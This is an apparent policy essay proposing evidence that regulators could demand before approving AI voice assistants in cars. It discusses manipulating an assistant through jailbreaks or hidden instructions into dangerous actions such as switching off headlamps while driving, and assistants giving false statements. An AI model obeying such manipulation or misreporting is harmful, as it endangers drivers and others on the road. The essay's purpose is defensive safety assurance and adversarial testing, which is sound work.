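Two Chinese schemes grade the AI in a car's cockpit, but neither measures safety. GB/Z 177.7-2026, a national guidance document, grades systems from L1 to L4 by how much decision-making authority they have, according to Gasgoo's *Smart Cockpit Experience Gains a New AI Benchmark* (2026). From L3, the system makes decisions on its own initiative instead of just carrying out commands. The research centre CATARC grades systems from C1 to C5 by how proactive they are. Its scale covers eight capabilities in nine scenarios, including health monitoring and emotional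 companionship, according to Gasgoo.

A high grade could even be a reason for more caution, because an assistant with more authority can do more damage if manipulated. Gasgoo cites the headlamp crash as an example of the unreliability that frustrates users. A scheme that measured how often the assistant gets commands right would provide some information about ordinary mistakes, but not about how the assistant behaves under attack. A buyer who sees "C5" on a sticker could easily mistake it for a safety rating.

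Euro NCAP rates car safety, but the part of its rating that is relevant here covers only the controls. City News Service lists five functions that now need physical controls for a car to get the best rating: the horn, turn signals, hazard lights, wipers and emergency call. Headlamps and defrosters are not on the list. The scheme is voluntary, though a poor rating can hurt sales.

### An evidence package for assistants

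An approval authority could ask for nine more kinds of evidence. The pass criteria below are illustrative and don't come from any authority.

| Evidence | Claim it supports | Possible pass criterion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inventory of tool calls | The authority knows what the assistant can do to the car | An assessor monitoring the car's network finds nothing missing from the list |
| Joint HARA and TARA | No team has left a weakness to another team | Every function has a rating, and every type of cause has a responsible team |
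| Proof of the enforcement layer | Manipulating the model can't cause the listed dangerous actions | No forbidden action for any combination of sensor readings, including missing ones |
| Ordinary-use tests | Mistakes are rare in everyday use | The 95 per cent upper bound for each risky function is below a limit fixed beforehand |
| Adversarial tests | Manipulation takes at least a certain effort | Five specialists with 200 hours each get no forbidden action past the vehicle software |
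| Driver studies | Drivers can recover from the remaining failures | All 29 drivers in a study recover, if the maker claims C2 |
| Re-validation | The evidence describes the software now in use | Each new model passes the same tests before customers get it |
| Supplier's evidence | The supplier has tested the model and will announce changes | An assessor can read the test reports, and the carmaker gets 60 days' notice of changes |
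| Incident reporting | The authority learns of failures that the tests missed | Serious cases reach the authority within five working days, with the tool calls |

### What the assistant can reach

The inventory has to come first, because engineers can't rate or protect a function they don't know the assistant can use. For each tool call, the inventory would list the possible settings, the conditions under which the vehicle software accepts the call, and who can trigger it.

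The Chinese ministries' October draft is a good precedent. Gasgoo's *What Will Hinder the Next Batch of New Vehicles from Launching?* (2026) reports that carmakers would have to declare 51 technical parameters, 41 on innovative designs and 10 on testing. Most of the design questions begin with "Is it equipped with". Under the old forms, officials could see which parts a car had but could hardly check whether the company had analysed how a new design might fail.

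A similar form could include the question "Can the assistant switch off the headlamps while the car is moving?" Lynk & Co would presumably have had to answer yes for the Z20. Zeekr might have answered no in good faith, because its cars were supposed to allow this only in Park, but the command "turn off all lights" would still have worked while the car was moving. An assessor therefore has to check the answers by monitoring which messages reach the car's equipment.

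An inventory of cockpit features can become very long. Gasgoo quotes an official of the Society of Automotive Engineers of China as saying that the number of features grew from 300 to 3,000 and then to 30,000 in successive years, while users regularly use about a dozen. Many may be harmless, but a list doesn't show which combinations are dangerous.

The joint analysis would use this list. ISO 26262 already requires communication between the functional safety and cybersecurity teams, and Regulation No. 155 requires a risk assessment, so the authority would mainly be asking the maker to combine two or three existing documents into one. The document should cover the same function whether the cause is a misheard word, a teasing child, a jailbreak for fun or a hidden instruction. If the maker excludes one of these causes as feature abuse, it would at least have to record that.

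The ratings depend on judgement, and manufacturers have an interest in keeping them low. An authority could limit this discretion by prescribing an exposure rating of E4 for failures whose timing a person can choose, and by requiring a second controllability rating for an assistant that works against the driver.

### Testing the software and the driver

For the enforcement layer, the maker would hand over the rules, the code and the results of an exhaustive test. UN Regulation No. 79 already requires makers of complex electronic steering systems to explain their safety concept to an independent technical service, which then checks how the system reacts to faults. An assessor could check the headlamp layer in the same way, by giving it false speed readings or none. For a layer as simple as the one in the previous section, the assessor could also repeat the exhaustive test.

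This is the strongest item in the package, but an assessor still has to judge whether the layer's rules are the right ones.

Ordinary-use tests can cover part of what the layer can't, such as misunderstandings and missing warnings. The statistical method in ISO 21448 is the obvious precedent. China's October draft is more traditional. According to Gasgoo, it requires at least 30,000 km of reliability testing and at least a year of environmental tests, and makers couldn't verify innovative designs with simulation reports alone.

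Distance driven is a poor measure of how thoroughly an assistant has been tested. At an average of 50 km/h, 30,000 km takes 600 hours. If testers give five commands an hour, that makes 3,000 commands, and if one in 10,000 concerns the lamps of a moving car, the test will probably include none. The maker would need to send a large number of text requests to the real software and test a smaller sample of spoken requests in a moving car. The spoken sample matters because driving noise can stop an assistant from responding. In industry tests cited by Gasgoo, the best systems responded to the wake word every time in a stationary car but only 91.5 to 99.67 per cent of the time with the noise of driving at 60 km/h.

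The main weakness is the choice of requests. A maker with an assistant already on sale can sample them from its logs, but a newcomer has to guess what people will say. The authority should also ask for the share of legitimate commands that the assistant refuses.

Regulation No. 155 is again the precedent for adversarial tests. It requires makers to test their security measures but doesn't prescribe how long the testing should last. Public bodies could also run some of these tests themselves, as GAO did with chatbots.

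The criterion in the table covers actions that get past the vehicle software, because skilled testers will probably manipulate the model sooner or later. A maker that required the model itself to resist 1,000 hours of attacks might never be able to sell the car. For speech, the maker could set no pass mark and report how long testers took to get a false statement, such as one about lane centring. That time is useful for comparing two versions of an assistant, but much less so once somebody publishes a phrase that works.

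Driver studies can support the controllability ratings. In the guidance to ISO 26262, C2 means that at least 90 per cent of drivers can avoid the harm, and C1 means at least 99 per cent. To show this with 95 per cent confidence, a maker needs 29 drivers for C2 (0.9^29 is about 0.047) and 299 for C1, with no failures. A European code of practice for driver assistance accepted 20 successes from 20 drivers, which shows, with similar confidence, that at least about 85 per cent of drivers can avoid the harm.

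A study with 29 drivers is affordable, but one with 299 is too expensive to run for every function, so a C1 rating will usually have to rest on other arguments, such as that a switch always overrides the assistant. Volunteers in a simulator may also be more alert than owners driving home. The study should include false confirmations from the assistant.

### Evidence after the sale

Regulation No. 156 and China's GB 44496 are the precedents for re-validating an assistant after its model changes. GB 44496 sets requirements for software updates and has applied to new types of car since July 2026, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*.

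If the layer's code and inputs stay the same when a maker updates the model, the layer's proof still holds and only the tests of the model have to be run again. Computers can do most of that work overnight. A maker with a strict layer could therefore update its model more cheaply than one that relies on the model's good behaviour, which seems like the right incentive.

A duty to test before every update could also delay urgent repairs. A month's delay to Lynk & Co's fix, for example, would have left drivers at risk. An authority could let manufacturers immediately release updates that only remove a function and test them afterwards, but require tests first when an update adds a function or replaces the model. It would have to state in the rule that replacing a model in a data centre counts as an update.

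Carmakers that buy their language models also depend on evidence from the supplier. Regulation No. 155 makes carmakers responsible for managing risks from suppliers. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required companies that supply general-purpose models in the EU to provide documentation to businesses that build on those models, and suppliers of the most capable models to carry out adversarial tests.

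These tests will mostly concern weapons, hacking and similar dangers, so they won't show whether the model obeys a carmaker's rule about headlamps. The supplier's notes on changes between versions may be more useful, because the carmaker can use them to decide when to repeat its own tests. But a supplier with many larger customers has little reason to give a carmaker 60 days' notice. An authority can't easily force a supplier abroad to cooperate, but it can refuse to approve a car whose maker has no such agreement.

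Incident reporting has precedents in the annual reports under Regulation No. 155, the monitoring of automated driving under the new UN rules, and the crash reports that NHTSA already receives. China is also drafting a mandatory standard on reporting safety events to a national platform. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, the draft covers cars with driver assistance or automated driving, so it would need an addition to cover language assistants in other cars.

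A reporting duty limited to crashes would miss most of the useful cases. Makers could also report dangerous tool calls that the layer blocked and commands that the driver reversed within seconds. A sudden rise in blocked headlamp commands might show, before anyone got hurt, that a new jailbreak was spreading. To limit the loss of privacy, messages that the assistant has read could stay in the car for a short time and be released only after an incident. China's Supreme People's Court took a step in this direction in September 2026, when it authorized courts to order companies to hand over complete records from automated driving and driver assistance when needed to establish the cause of a crash, the same guide reports.

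### Objections to the package

The most obvious objection is cost. The full package would be excessive for an assistant that can only play music and set the temperature, and an authority could approve such an assistant with only an inventory and a short analysis. It could require the remaining items only for functions that can injure someone and that drivers can't easily control, the same criteria SOTIF engineers use. The inventory and the proof of the layer are among the cheaper items, while driver studies and long adversarial tests cost the most. A small carmaker that can't afford those studies and tests can remove the function.

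Global Times reports that the Chinese carmakers' association welcomed the October draft and said that insufficient testing had created hidden risks. But a trade association's public support for a draft from four ministries is not strong evidence about what the tests would cost.

Suppliers and carmakers will object that the evidence contains trade secrets, and a published list of successful jailbreaks would help attackers. These are good reasons to keep the detailed file confidential, as authorities normally do in type approval, but not to withhold it from the authority. Makers could publish a summary with the number of risky functions, the upper bounds and the hours of adversarial testing, so that buyers and other engineers don't have to rely entirely on the authority's judgment.

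The objection that tests go stale is partly right, which is a reason to rely on the layer where possible and repeat the other tests. Without any tests, a carmaker would know even less about the new model.

**A ban on certain functions** would be simpler than any of this, since officials could write the rule in one sentence and test it in an afternoon. It is probably the better policy for switching off the headlamps of a moving car, because few drivers need to do this by voice, the possible harm is severe, and Lynk & Co has already removed the function.

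They would still have to test such a rule, because it can fail, as Zeekr's did. A ban therefore removes the need for the statistics and the driver study for that function, but not the need for the inventory or for proof that the vehicle software enforces the ban.

For other functions, a ban would do more harm. A driver whose windscreen suddenly mists up benefits from being able to ask for the defroster, and someone with limited use of their hands may depend on voice control for the wipers. The October draft similarly sets stricter rules for some physical designs than for others. According to Gasgoo, it bans foldable screens outright, allows fully reclining seats only if the car locks the function while moving, and requires an extra assessment for cars that have only electronic mirrors. Gasgoo says the rules differ according to whether people have a second, reliable way to stay safe when the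 new design fails.

Applied to assistants, that principle would let a driver operate the wipers by voice as long as a stalk always takes priority. Switching off the headlamps, lane assist or the drowsiness alarm in a moving car would require a physical action. Banning functions would not stop the assistant from making false statements, so tests of what it says would still be necessary even in a car where it can operate nothing.
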